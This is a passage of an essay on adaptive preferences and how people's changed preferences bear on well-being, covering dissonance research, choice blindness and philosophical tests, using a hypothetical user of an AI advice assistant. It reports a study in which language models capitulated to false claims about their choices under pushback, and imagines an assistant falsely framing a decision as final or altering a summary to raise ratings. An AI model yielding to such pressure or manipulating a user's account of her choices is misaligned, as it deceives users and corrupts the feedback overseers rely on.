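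They also found a recovery on the General Health Questionnaire, which covers symptoms of distress such as lost sleep. Questions about specific symptoms leave a person less room to redefine the scale. But many of the possible answers are comparisons with her usual state, and after three years of disability her idea of what is usual may have changed.

The poverty study provides indirect evidence against recalibration. If every setback led people to lower their standards for a "7", the ratings of people who stayed poor should have risen even if they felt no better. The ratings mostly stayed flat. So either people did not recalibrate much, or they felt steadily worse and recalibration hid it. The second possibility seems less likely because the two changes would have to roughly cancel out, even after adjusting for how poor people were. However, poverty may affect people's standards less than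 illness does.

Comparing each person's ratings with her own earlier ones corrects for differences between people, such as when one person never rates anything above an 8 and another often gives 10s. But it assumes that each person keeps using the scale the same way over time, and scale recalibration violates that assumption.

We can avoid the rating scale by asking patients about a trade. For example, we could ask someone on dialysis how many months of life she would give up to have healthy kidneys. Suppose she rates her happiness as highly as a healthy person does but would give up a year. Both answers could be accurate, because she may feel cheerful on most days and still want to travel without planning around dialysis. In that case her rating reflects her mood but not how much she minds the illness. We could put the same question to people who used to be on dialysis and now have a working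 transplant. If they would give up more than current patients, this might be because they know what they have regained or because they have forgotten how well they used to cope. Asking about a trade avoids recalibration, but the answers still depend on what people remember and can imagine.

### Why one correction will not work

The company that makes Ruth's assistant might hope to correct later ratings for adaptation. The fixed-effects estimate for moderate disability is that about half of the initial loss disappears within a few years. If the company used this estimate, it would double any loss it found in late ratings to recover the original effect.

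Doubling the later loss works for moderate disability, where a loss of 0.2 points becomes the original 0.4. But a person who has been poor for four years may still be 0.25 points below her old level because the effect has hardly changed, and doubling that loss would overstate the harm by 0.25 points. If someone has fully adapted to a divorce, her late rating shows no loss, so doubling it still gives zero and misses the years in which the divorce made her unhappy.

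A separate correction for each kind of event would be better, but researchers disagree about the right figures even for disability, which they have studied closely. For moderate disability, published estimates range from no adaptation to complete adaptation. These estimates are also group averages. An average recovery of half the loss could mean that everyone recovers half, or that half the people recover completely and the rest not at all. An average can help the company interpret a thousand ratings, but it is much less useful for interpreting Ruth's.

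Ruth's move also combined higher pay, perhaps a more prestigious job, a longer commute and fewer friends nearby. If the German results apply to her, the pleasure of the extra money may fade within a few years while the effect of the prestige lasts. But the Swedish lottery players were still more satisfied over a decade after getting their money. Ruth's single rating combines all these effects at whatever stage each has reached, so the company would need to ask about them separately before it could begin to correct the rating.

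### When adjusting is a benefit

A correction of this kind also treats adaptation as measurement error, although on most theories of well-being a person benefits when she comes to suffer less. Suppose an injury lowers someone's happiness by 0.6 points, and after three years the loss shrinks to 0.4. Adding up the yearly losses, she loses 4.6 points over ten years, instead of the 6 she would have lost if she had never adjusted. A hedonist who trusts these numbers should count the difference as a real gain. On Sumner's view it is also a gain, provided that her satisfaction is authentic.

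Oswald and Powdthavee apply this to compensation for injuries. They consider a judge who wants to award an injured person enough money to make her as happy as she was before. In their simplest model, her well-being before the injury is v(y) + h, where v(y) is the well-being she gets from her income y and h stands for her health. After the injury she can't work and receives a smaller income z from benefits, so her well-being is v(z) + h − D. D is the unhappiness the disability causes, and it shrinks over time. The judge should therefore choose an award c that makes v(z + c) equal to v(y) + D. The more completely she adapts, the smaller D becomes and the less she should receive, though even if D reached zero she would still be owed her lost income, y − z.

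Sen could object that the judge is compensating her for the wrong thing. If she can no longer climb stairs, she has lost an ability, and she hasn't regained it by minding less. On his view she may be owed a ramp or a lift even if she is as happy as ever. (Philosophers also dispute whether a disability makes a person worse off at all once she has adjusted to it.) The blind person who learns Braille is an easier case, because she suffers less and can also read again. Hedonists and capability theorists can agree that she is better off for having learned it.

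None of this shows that the original event was good for the person. The 61 Britons had recovered some of their satisfaction after two years, which was good for them, but they were still 0.7 points below where they started. Ruth's loneliness faded too, but she might never have been lonely at home.

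## Do people come to like what they were given because they were given it?

Getting used to a new city takes months, but accepting the job could by itself have made Ruth warm to it within a week, before she started work. Psychologists usually explain this with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions don't fit together.

According to the theory, Ruth is uncomfortable because she thinks of herself as someone who looks after her friendships, yet she has just agreed to move away from her friends. She could resolve the conflict by withdrawing her acceptance, but that would be difficult and embarrassing. It is easier to change her mind about the options, so she dwells on the salary and the interesting work, and starts to remember how often her friends cancelled on her. Her discomfort fades, but she keeps the new opinion. She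 could also ease the discomfort by deciding that it matters little where one lives, or by telling herself that she had no real choice.

The theory predicts the most change after a close decision, because the option Ruth turned down then has many good points that count against her choice. The psychologist Daryl Bem explained the change without appealing to discomfort. He proposed that people partly work out what they like by observing what they do, so Ruth may infer from having taken the job that she likes it. On either account, her approval would rise whether or not the job was good for her.

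### Rate, choose, rate again

The standard test of this idea is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, such as posters or music albums, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Ratings usually rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this widening gap the "spreading of alternatives", and for half a century they took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

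In 2010, Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the gap in ratings between chosen and rejected items would widen even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes an item, and their choice provides further information. When researchers group items into chosen and rejected, the chosen ones will tend to be those people liked better all along.

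Suppose that Ruth rates posters from 1 to 10, and that each rating misses her true liking by exactly one point, upwards or downwards with equal chance. She gives two posters a 7. Her true liking for each is therefore 6 or 8, and we can assume that these are equally likely. She then chooses the poster she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally. Her true liking never changes. Her second ratings again miss by a point in either direction, so on average they equal her true liking:

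| True liking for the two posters | How often | Average second rating of the chosen poster | Average second rating of the rejected poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 6 | 1 in 4 | 6 | 6 |
| One 6, the other 8 | 2 in 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Both 8 | 1 in 4 | 8 | 8 |
| All cases | | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Both posters started at 7, so on average the chosen one gains half a point and the rejected one loses half a point. A researcher would record a spread of one point and might attribute it to dissonance, although Ruth's liking for each poster has not changed.

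Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated experiments on imaginary participants whose preferences could not change. The gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected items still widened after close choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. If someone rates one poster 9 and another 3, we learn little more when she chooses the first. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, but because an easy choice leaves little to explain away. So when real experiments find this pattern, as they tend to, it does not favour the theory.

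Some researchers had used a control group that rated the items twice without choosing. But when they compared the groups, they commonly left out participants who had chosen the item they first rated lower, as about a quarter do. The control group still included people who would have made the same choice, so the groups differed in their preferences even if choosing had no effect.

A developer could make this mistake with real advice. Suppose it asks users to rate two job offers, records which one they accept, and asks them to rate both again before they start work. The average rating of the accepted jobs will probably rise even if accepting a job doesn't make anyone like it more, because people who accept a job after a close decision tend to have already liked it slightly more than their first rating suggested.

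Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that the theorem behind Chen and Risen's objection is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a more limited form. The poster example does not depend on the general theorem, and Chen and Risen also demonstrated the problem in an experiment.

### Removing the artefact

The experiment varied when people chose. One group rated the items, chose, and rated them again. A second group rated the items twice and then chose. Choosing could not have affected the second group's ratings, but the gap between the items they later chose and those they later rejected still widened. (In the example above, the averages would also be 7.5 and 6.5 if Ruth chose last.) A real effect of choosing must therefore appear as a greater widening in the first group than in the second. As Izuma and Murayama report, Chen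 and Risen found no such effect in their first study. In the second, they made the choice more important to participants, and the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Another solution is to make sure the choice reveals nothing about what people like. Izuma and Murayama describe a study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen for two thousandths of a second and asked them to choose one. The screen showed only meaningless strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. When a computer made the choice, their ratings did not change.

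On this evidence, people have to believe they picked something to come to like it, and merely being given it is not enough. However, the effect was significant only on a one-sided test, and rating a holiday destination is very different from living in a city.

Izuma and Murayama combined four results free of the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of free-choice experiments. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs without the artefact. They estimated an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and found no evidence that selective publication explained it. Choosing does seem to change preferences, though by less than psychologists used to believe.

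Merely choosing an option may not change people's preferences in every setting. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, which found no support for such an effect. This may be because a gamble with stated odds and prizes is less open to reinterpretation than a poster.

There is also little evidence about delays as long as Ruth's. One study that corrected for the artefact found that choosing affected preferences immediately afterwards. The researchers tested people again three years later but, according to Izuma and Murayama, did not report a significant effect. Even when a choice does change a preference, the person may not be rationalising. A hard decision can make her examine features of the options she had not considered, and her new preference may be better informed.

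### Arguing for higher fees

In induced compliance, another well-known dissonance experiment, researchers get students to write arguments for something they oppose. They remind some students that they are free to refuse, and simply tell the others to write. Students who feel free cannot blame the researcher for what they wrote, so dissonance theory predicts that they will change their opinions to match it more than the others will.

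Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment with only 10 people in each group, which found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. At most laboratories, students argued for an increase in tuition fees. They rated their agreement with the increase from 1 to 9, at least a week before writing and again right after. A third group instead suggested other topics for a university committee to look into.

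| What students did | Agreement before | Agreement after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the increase, with a reminder that they could refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Argued for the increase, without the reminder | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, with the reminder | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

(The last column includes only students who answered both times, so it does not exactly match the difference between the other two.)

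Reminding students that they could refuse made them feel freer but made no measurable difference to their opinions. On a 9-point scale, those who argued for the increase rated their freedom to decline at 6.5 with the reminder and 4.4 without it. Arguing for the increase did raise agreement by about half a point more than writing about something else.

Dissonance could explain this half point, since students who argued for the fee increase reported more discomfort and conflict than the third group. However, among those who had the reminder, the students who felt most uncomfortable tended to support the increase less afterwards, which we would not expect if discomfort had caused the change. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that students who spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees found some of those reasons convincing.

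Critics objected that even the students who did not get the reminder felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply that the equivalent group felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers still interpreted as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer while arguing for the increase also changed their opinions more. But the researchers did not randomly assign how free each student felt, and a student who strongly opposed higher fees might have both felt less free to refuse and been harder to persuade.

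Sleegers and colleagues accept that their result does not refute dissonance theory, because they tested only one kind of experiment. Their result doesn't cast doubt on the free-choice estimate from Enisman and colleagues, which concerns a different task. For the same reason, that estimate is not evidence that reminding students of their freedom changes what they believe about fees.

The free-choice studies are relevant to Ruth's decision to accept the job, and the essay experiment is relevant to what she has said about it since. If her relatives keep asking why she moved and she keeps giving them good reasons, she may persuade herself, whether or not she felt free when she accepted. An assistant could have the same effect by asking her to list the advantages of her new life just before asking her to rate it.

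### Outcomes that people cannot undo

Ruth could have refused the job, but people also have to live with outcomes that others decided for them. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin compared attitudes before and after three expected changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people viewed the change more favourably in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before.

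They already knew the change was coming, so the news of it cannot explain the shift. They also had little time to learn about its consequences, though some may have discovered that a ban was less of a nuisance than they had feared. Other events in the same week could have influenced opinion too, and these are harder to rule out in a field study than in a laboratory. An opponent of a policy can also come to view it slightly more favourably and still want it repealed.

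These people had not chosen the outcome, or at least could not have brought it about alone. This seems to conflict with the holiday study, where ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. The difference may be that nobody had to live with the computer's choice, whereas San Francisco residents could not ignore the law.

Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert tested more directly whether people like an outcome more when it is final. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), they had photography students choose one of their own two prints to keep, and let only some of them swap it later. Those who could not swap ended up liking their print more, although students did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference. Students who can still swap have a reason to keep comparing the two prints, so they keep noticing the faults in the one they chose. Noticing those faults is no use to students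 who cannot swap. But being stuck with a photograph matters little, and the size of the effect may be quite different for a job.

An option can also go out of reach because someone tried to get it and failed. Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?*, gave people false feedback on a practice round of a test. Those told they had done badly expected to be less happy with a later top score than those told they had done well. When the researchers then gave everyone a top score, the two groups were about equally happy. The people who had "failed" still cared about success but had misjudged how much they would enjoy it. In Elster's terms, this is closer to wishful thinking than to adaptation.

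Suppose Ruth applied for a job in her home town after six months away, did not get it, and now says she would not have enjoyed it. Her remark could be a poor guide to how she would feel living there. The company should be cautious about treating it as evidence that moving away was right.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Researchers have also deceived people about which option they chose. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers first did this in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness. They have since found it in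 choices between jams or teas and in answers to questions about moral and political issues.

Someone who seems not to notice a swap has not necessarily come to prefer what she received. She may have forgotten a face she saw for a few seconds, or liked the two about equally. She may even have noticed and kept quiet to avoid an awkward conversation. To find out whether her preference changed, researchers have to let her choose again.

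In the later study, Johansson and colleagues had 40 people each choose between 15 pairs of faces. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen. Everyone then chose from the same 15 pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated each face on its own. The researchers compared the swapped pairs with three others where people had also explained their choice but had received the photograph they chose.

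People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap. After a swap, they chose their original face again only 56.6% of the time. When they had not noticed the swap, they did so only 43.8% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had originally rejected.

The 56.6% figure is better for judging the effect because it includes every swap. People may notice a swap more easily when they strongly prefer one face. If so, their choices between the pairs with unnoticed swaps would have been less consistent anyway. The difference between 93.3% and 56.6% is also far too large to dismiss as Chen and Risen's artefact, since the experimenter decided which choices to reverse without regard to what people liked.

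The separate ratings changed as well. In pairs without a swap, people rated their original choice 1.2 points higher than the other face on a 10-point scale. In swapped pairs the gap was only 0.2 points, mainly because their rating of the rejected face had risen. Just after the swap, they had rated their original choice 0.35 points lower than the other face, so part of the effect had worn off by the end of the session.

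A person who chose the same face twice might only have wanted to be consistent with what she thought she had said. That is less likely to explain the final ratings, which she gave for one face at a time. But she had also explained why the swapped face was attractive, and she may have convinced herself, as the students writing about fees may have. We cannot tell from the experiment how much of the change came from believing she had chosen the face and how much from arguing for it.

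### Swapped answers in AI feedback

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on the kind of feedback that AI developers collect. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one in each pair. After some of these comparisons, a new page showed them the answer they had picked, and they were asked to justify it. Four times per worker, the page showed the other answer instead. Workers did not point out the switch in 91% of these 200 cases.

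The justifications suggest that fewer workers were completely fooled. In 21% of swaps, the justification drew on the content of the answer on the screen. In 34.5%, it instead matched the answer the worker had originally selected. In another 35.5%, it was too vague to match either answer (for example, "Good response. I like it"). Wu classified the justifications using language models and some manual checking, so these percentages are approximate.

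Wu did not ask the workers to compare the same pairs again, so this experiment is much weaker evidence of preference change than the one with faces. Wu cites the face experiment to argue that choice blindness changes preferences, but a worker's opinion of two unfamiliar texts may not change in the same way.

An unnoticed swap also does not mean that the worker's original selection was wrong, since she made it before the page changed and a normal system would have recorded it correctly. But unnoticed swaps do give some reason to think that many selections were weakly held. The low agreement with existing labels is another reason to think so, since workers matched the labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have produced about 50%.

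Weak or mistaken selections can be hard for a developer to detect. Wu reversed some of the labels in preference data and then trained reward models on it. These models learn from people's selections to predict which answer they would prefer. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, the smaller of the two models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at picking the preferred answer. The damage was much greater when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs where the preference was least clear than when Wu reversed the 30% where it was clearest. Raters' selections are probably also least stable in close comparisons. Because Wu introduced these errors, the experiment doesn't measure how common they are in real feedback.

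Language models may not be more reliable raters. Wu falsely told fifteen of them, without any pressure, that they had selected the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, as long as their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when Wu said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

A false record of a choice could be a bigger problem for hindsight feedback. A year after the conversation, Ruth may not remember exactly what she wanted or what the assistant recommended, and the company might show her a summary before asking for a rating. Suppose she had told the assistant she would rather stay at home, but the summary says she had always wanted to move. She might not notice the mistake, and might sincerely explain why she had wanted to move.

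### Making an outcome look chosen or final

The company could also influence Ruth's answer without telling her anything false, by asking about "the job you chose" instead of "the job we recommended". The free-choice experiments are the best reason to expect this to raise her rating, because many studies that remove the artefact now support an effect of choosing. But they compare people who chose with people who did not, or who chose later. Ruth already knows that she accepted the job, so a reminder would probably have a smaller effect and might have none. Reminding students that they were free to refuse did not change their opinions about fees.

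The evidence that finality raises approval is weaker. If the company told Ruth that her decision was final, she might stop comparing the city with her home town and become happier with the city. The photography experiment suggests this, and Laurin's studies are consistent with it, but neither involved a personal decision as important as moving. Her extra approval also need not all be false, since she might really enjoy her evenings more once she stopped wondering about going home.

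The risk is clearer if she could still go home. Suppose her old employer would take her back at any time in the next month, and she would be better off there. If the assistant described the move as permanent, she might settle in, rate it more highly and never call to ask for her job back.

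## When is a changed preference a distortion, and when is it learning?

Ruth might grow fond of the city because she joined a choir there and discovered she loves singing. Or she might grow fond of it because her assistant led her to believe, falsely, that she could never go home. Most people would say that the choir taught her something about what she enjoys and that the false belief distorted her preference. The difference is harder to explain, since her circumstances changed what she wants in both cases.

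Philosophers writing after Elster, Sen and Nussbaum have proposed several tests. We can compare them on three invented people:

- A listener spends a winter looking after a house where the only records are Bartók's string quartets. At first she finds them ugly. By spring she prefers them to the songs she used to play, and she still does once she is home with all her own music.
- A prisoner is serving a fair sentence in a decent prison for a robbery he committed. For years he wanted only to get out. Now he says that he is content with his cell, that life outside is noisy and pointless, and that he would turn down an early release. He has not noticed that he began to think this after his last appeal failed.
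- A woman used to spend most evenings with friends. After a year with an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, she would rather talk to it, because it is never tired or cross. Her friends live nearby and still invite her.

All three have thought about their new preferences and stand by them.

Whether a preference has adapted depends on which options the person is comparing. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose great music and chooses philosophy. She preferred philosophy to law all along, so that preference has not adapted. She has an adaptive preference only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could compose great music. Similarly, a man who prefers his cell to a crowded dormitory may still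 long to go home, but the prisoner in the example would refuse to go. Inconvenience can also mislead an observer about what someone prefers. If the woman's friends had moved two hours away, she might choose the companion on a weekday evening just to avoid the journey.

### Causes that have to stay hidden

Elster distrusted the fox's change of mind but not a Stoic's deliberate training, partly because the fox's change was unconscious. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy either, and nobody distrusts their desire to eat or sleep for that reason. He thinks the problem is preferences with covert explanations, meaning explanations that would no longer hold if the person knew about them.

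His clearest example comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience come out wanting ice cream and thinking they want it because it is nice. If the manager told them about the frames, some would disown the desire and others would find their own reasons for it. Either way, the frames alone would no longer explain what they want. Similarly, the fox could not go on thinking the grapes were sour if he realised he thought so only because he couldn't reach them.

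Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person has not decided for herself if her own reasons play no part in the true explanation of what she wants. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) extends this test to well-being, arguing that satisfying a preference improves a person's life only if the preference has no covert explanation. If so, an assistant that covertly gave Ruth a taste for status would do her no good by satisfying it.

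We could also turn the test into an experiment by telling the person what we think caused her preference and seeing whether she keeps it. However, she might keep it by inventing new reasons, as people did when researchers secretly swapped the face they had chosen for another and asked them to explain their choice.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that the argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Suppose the cinema had flashed pictures of vegetables, and a man who used to hate vegetables now enjoys them and is healthier. The cinema wronged him by influencing him without his consent, but it is much less clear that his enjoyment is defective.

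The test may also be too lenient. Suppose the prisoner had deliberately set out to stop wanting freedom because the longing was unbearable. Nothing about this would be hidden from him. Colburn would treat it as character planning, which he thinks can support autonomy if the person, on reflection, approves of the character he is trying to acquire. He also mentions David Zimmerman's worry that, on Elster's view, such planning is hard to distinguish from self-abnegation, where someone with terrible options deliberately gets rid of the desires that make him unhappy. The prisoner's openness with himself about the process does not remove this worry.

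### Causes that are unjust

A preference can be troubling even if what the person wants is not. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, observes that altruistic preferences can be admirable if they form in another way. If a person's altruism is genuine but her consent still seems not to count fully, the reason must lie in how her preference formed. But outside influence alone can't be the reason, because it affects every preference.

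Enoch proposes that the relevant influence is injustice. He describes a woman in a society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can have more than enough to eat. She prefers to go hungry and wholeheartedly approves of her preference. On many theories of autonomy, her approval would make the preference more fully her own. Enoch thinks it may only show how deep the oppression goes. A social order that violates her rights has shaped what she wants, so when she acts on her preference she is serving other people's purposes more than directing her own life.

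If someone offered you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it was true. A would-be composer is in a similar position if she comes to prefer philosophy only because longing for music makes her miserable. Her misery is a reason to stop wanting music, but it does not show that philosophy is the better career. Enoch thinks many adaptive preferences are irrational in this limited way. They may still be very useful to the people who have them, and they can be as much a person's own as any other preference.

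An injustice also has to affect the preference in the right way. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with a piano and little else, and that he comes to love playing it. He would never have done so without the kidnapping, but the love still seems to be his own, because the injustice of his confinement makes no difference to how it developed. He admits that he has no full account of when an injustice affects a preference in the right way. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. He allows that a person can later make a preference shaped by injustice her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

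Suppose people in two villages have come to want very little food, in one because a landlord steals the grain and in the other because the rains fail. Enoch accepts that people in the second village may be fully autonomous, provided they feel no inner conflict about wanting so little. Distinguishing the villages in this way may be right for consent, since the landlord should not be able to use the villagers' acceptance to excuse the theft. But in both villages, people's contentment is equally poor evidence that they have enough to eat.

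Enoch's question is partly about what other people may do. According to Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, the proposal implies that choices that fail the test lack the usual protection against interference. Enoch warns that overriding a person for her own good still attacks her right to the final say over her life. The company that advised Ruth has a different question, and her gladness could mislead it even if nobody had treated her unjustly.

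### What the preference is for

Serene Khader judges adaptive preferences mainly by their content. A review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a three-part definition. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed under conditions that do not support that flourishing, and is one we believe she might be persuaded to change if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

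Khader wrote for organisations that want to help poor and oppressed women without treating them as incapable of choosing. She argues that these women's preferences need not be irrational or unconscious, or show a lack of autonomy. She also warns against three mistakes that outsiders make. They may think a woman prefers her situation when she is making the best of bad options. They may overlook a trade-off that others have forced on her, such as risking HIV because she could lose her income and her safety if she refused her husband. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

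Khader's definition fits the woman who goes hungry for her husband. It also deals with Enoch's example against judging preferences by content alone, in which a woman gives up food for her husband purely out of love, in a society where nobody expects it. She wants the same thing as the first woman, but she formed her preference under better conditions, so Khader's second requirement excludes it.

Another of Enoch's examples, in which a clinic brainwashes a man into giving up drink, is harder to accommodate. Sobriety is good for him, so his new preference is not adaptive in Khader's sense. That classification makes sense if we want to know which preferences to help people change. But if he praises the clinic, his praise may only show that the brainwashing worked. We can use a test of content to conclude that the outcome was good, but we would be relying on our view of sobriety and not on what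 he says.

Khader's third requirement reintroduces later approval, because applying it means predicting what the woman would prefer after living under better conditions. Better conditions can also make people adapt. Nussbaum faced the same problem when she relied on literate women's refusal to go back to illiteracy.

### Reflection

We could let the person herself judge whether her changed preference is a distortion. Bruckner thinks many adaptive preferences are fully rational and relies on the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. If the would-be composer thinks about her career, understands that she first took up philosophy because she could not compose, and is still glad to be a philosopher, it would be strange to tell her she is mistaken because of how her preference arose.

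This approach respects people more than Khader's does, because nobody else has to decide what a flourishing life contains. But the woman who goes hungry would also pass its test, since she has no doubts about her preference. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a case where reflection makes things worse. A woman brought up to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and even more strongly wants to be free of such disobedient wishes. If she reflects, she will side with obedience. Yet her reluctance to wash up seems more her own than the standard she uses to condemn it. Colburn adds that this standard could itself be an adaptation, if her society offers few opportunities to independent women.

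Stricter reflection might help, in which she considers how she came to value obedience and what her life might be like without it. But if we require people to know everything relevant about every alternative, almost nobody will pass. Enoch suggests that the motives behind an endorsement should be free of the original problem. We would then have to check those motives too, rather than rely only on her saying that she had thought about it.

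### Does adaptation matter at all?

Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous combines several of these concerns. The information requirement is easy to apply to someone whom an assistant has deceived. If Ruth is satisfied only because she does not know that her old employer would take her back, her satisfaction is not informed. The autonomy requirement is harder to apply because we need a test for autonomy, and tests based on hidden causes, injustice and reflection give different results.

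Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that philosophers pay too much attention to adaptation. When an adaptive preference is troubling, he thinks, some other moral or evaluative consideration explains why. To see the appeal of this view, suppose the hungry woman had wanted to starve herself since childhood and her circumstances had nothing to do with it. We would worry about her just as much. Nobody worries about the young Nussbaum's lost wish to sing opera, although that was an adaptation too.

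*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences involve an error of reasoning in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. Ruth might make this error if she had always valued independence, meaning running her own life, and now defends her move by saying that it made her independent, meaning that she no longer has anyone to rely on. This is like scale recalibration, except that it affects her reasons instead of her ratings. The error could explain what is wrong with some adaptive preferences, though nothing suggests that the hungry woman has made it.

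Desire theorists have a further reason to doubt that a desire's history matters. Enoch observes that if a desire is like an itch, scratching it helps equally however it arose. A desire theorist could instead treat desires as responses to reasons, so that it matters why a person has them. But the theory would then depend on facts about what is worth wanting and would lose much of its advantage over an objective list theory.

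Dorsey's argument seems strong as a claim about what makes an outcome good or bad, but it leaves open how much we can learn from what people say about the outcome. Someone who has worked in a bakery for years may no longer notice the smell of bread. She is not defective or irrational, but we should not rely on her to tell us whether the shop smells of bread. Similarly, adaptation could make Ruth's approval less informative even if it does not make her preference worse.

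### Disabled people's testimony

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who argues that being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off, objects to using adaptation to discount people's testimony. Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say they would not want to stop being disabled. Others often reply that these people have merely adapted. On this view, a blind woman has come to accept being blind because she cannot get her sight back, and she now mistakes that acceptance for a good life.

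Barnes replies that this assumes what it is supposed to show. A gay man may be glad to be gay even though he could not become straight and other people have made his life harder because he is gay. Most people now would not dismiss his gladness as an adaptive preference, because they do not think being gay is bad for him. They treat the blind woman differently because they already believe blindness is bad for her. But that is the question, and she is one of the people best placed to answer it. If we believe her only when she says her life is bad, nothing she says can count against our belief.

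Sen and Nussbaum's cases differ from the blind woman's because observers could find out that the women in Andhra Pradesh were malnourished without asking them whether they felt well, so Barnes can accept that those women had adapted to something harmful. Observers can also count the jobs the blind woman did not get and the websites she cannot use, but these may show only that employers and designers have treated her badly. They do not settle whether blindness would be bad for her in a society that accommodated it.

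One could reply to Barnes that adaptation only lowers the weight of testimony. A court may rely less on a witness who is the defendant's sister than on a stranger, but it does not ignore her. We could likewise listen to the blind woman but give her report somewhat less weight.

Discounting her report is clearly better than dismissing it, but whether this meets the objection depends on how we choose the discount. If we discount her report because we are confident that blindness is bad, we make the same mistake on a smaller scale. We would need an estimate of adaptation's effect on reports, and someone who thinks blindness is neutral would have to be able to accept that estimate too. For example, we might test whether people who have long lived with a condition fail to report changes that we can measure independently.

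We would also have to apply the discount to everyone. Most sighted people have always been able to see, and they have built their lives around it. If adaptation makes the blind woman's opinion of her life less reliable, then sighted people's opinion that they could not live well without sight should be less reliable too. She knows what it is like to be blind, and if she lost her sight as an adult, she knows both lives. After a fair discount, her testimony might still outweigh theirs. Someone born blind is different because she has never had to give up seeing, although she may have formed her preferences around what she could do.

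Discounting disabled people's favourable reports about their lives could leave those reports with almost no weight. If adaptation would lead nearly every disabled person to report a good life whatever disability was really like, a thousand such reports would be little better evidence than one. Calling this a discount would not answer Barnes. But adaptation does not seem to be that powerful, since on most estimates the newly disabled people in the British panel did not fully recover their satisfaction.

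So the reply works only if we measure the discount without assuming that disability is bad, and apply it to non-disabled people too. Few people who cite adaptation in everyday arguments do either. Barnes's objection removes a bad reason for ignoring people who say that disability is neutral, but it does not by itself show that they are right. We may still have other evidence on the question.

### The tests on the three cases

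This is how the tests apply to the listener, the prisoner and the woman with the AI companion:

| Test | Listener | Prisoner | Woman with the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something change the preference that could work only while hidden? | No | Yes | Unclear: it depends how the companion keeps her interest |
| Did an injustice to the person shape it? | No | No, as he is guilty and his sentence is fair | Only if the company wronged her |
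| Is it inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and likely to change in better ones? | No | Probably yes | Probably no, as her conditions were good |
| Does the person endorse it on reflection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the person's satisfaction informed and autonomous? | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear |
| What follows from the adaptation itself, on Dorsey's view? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

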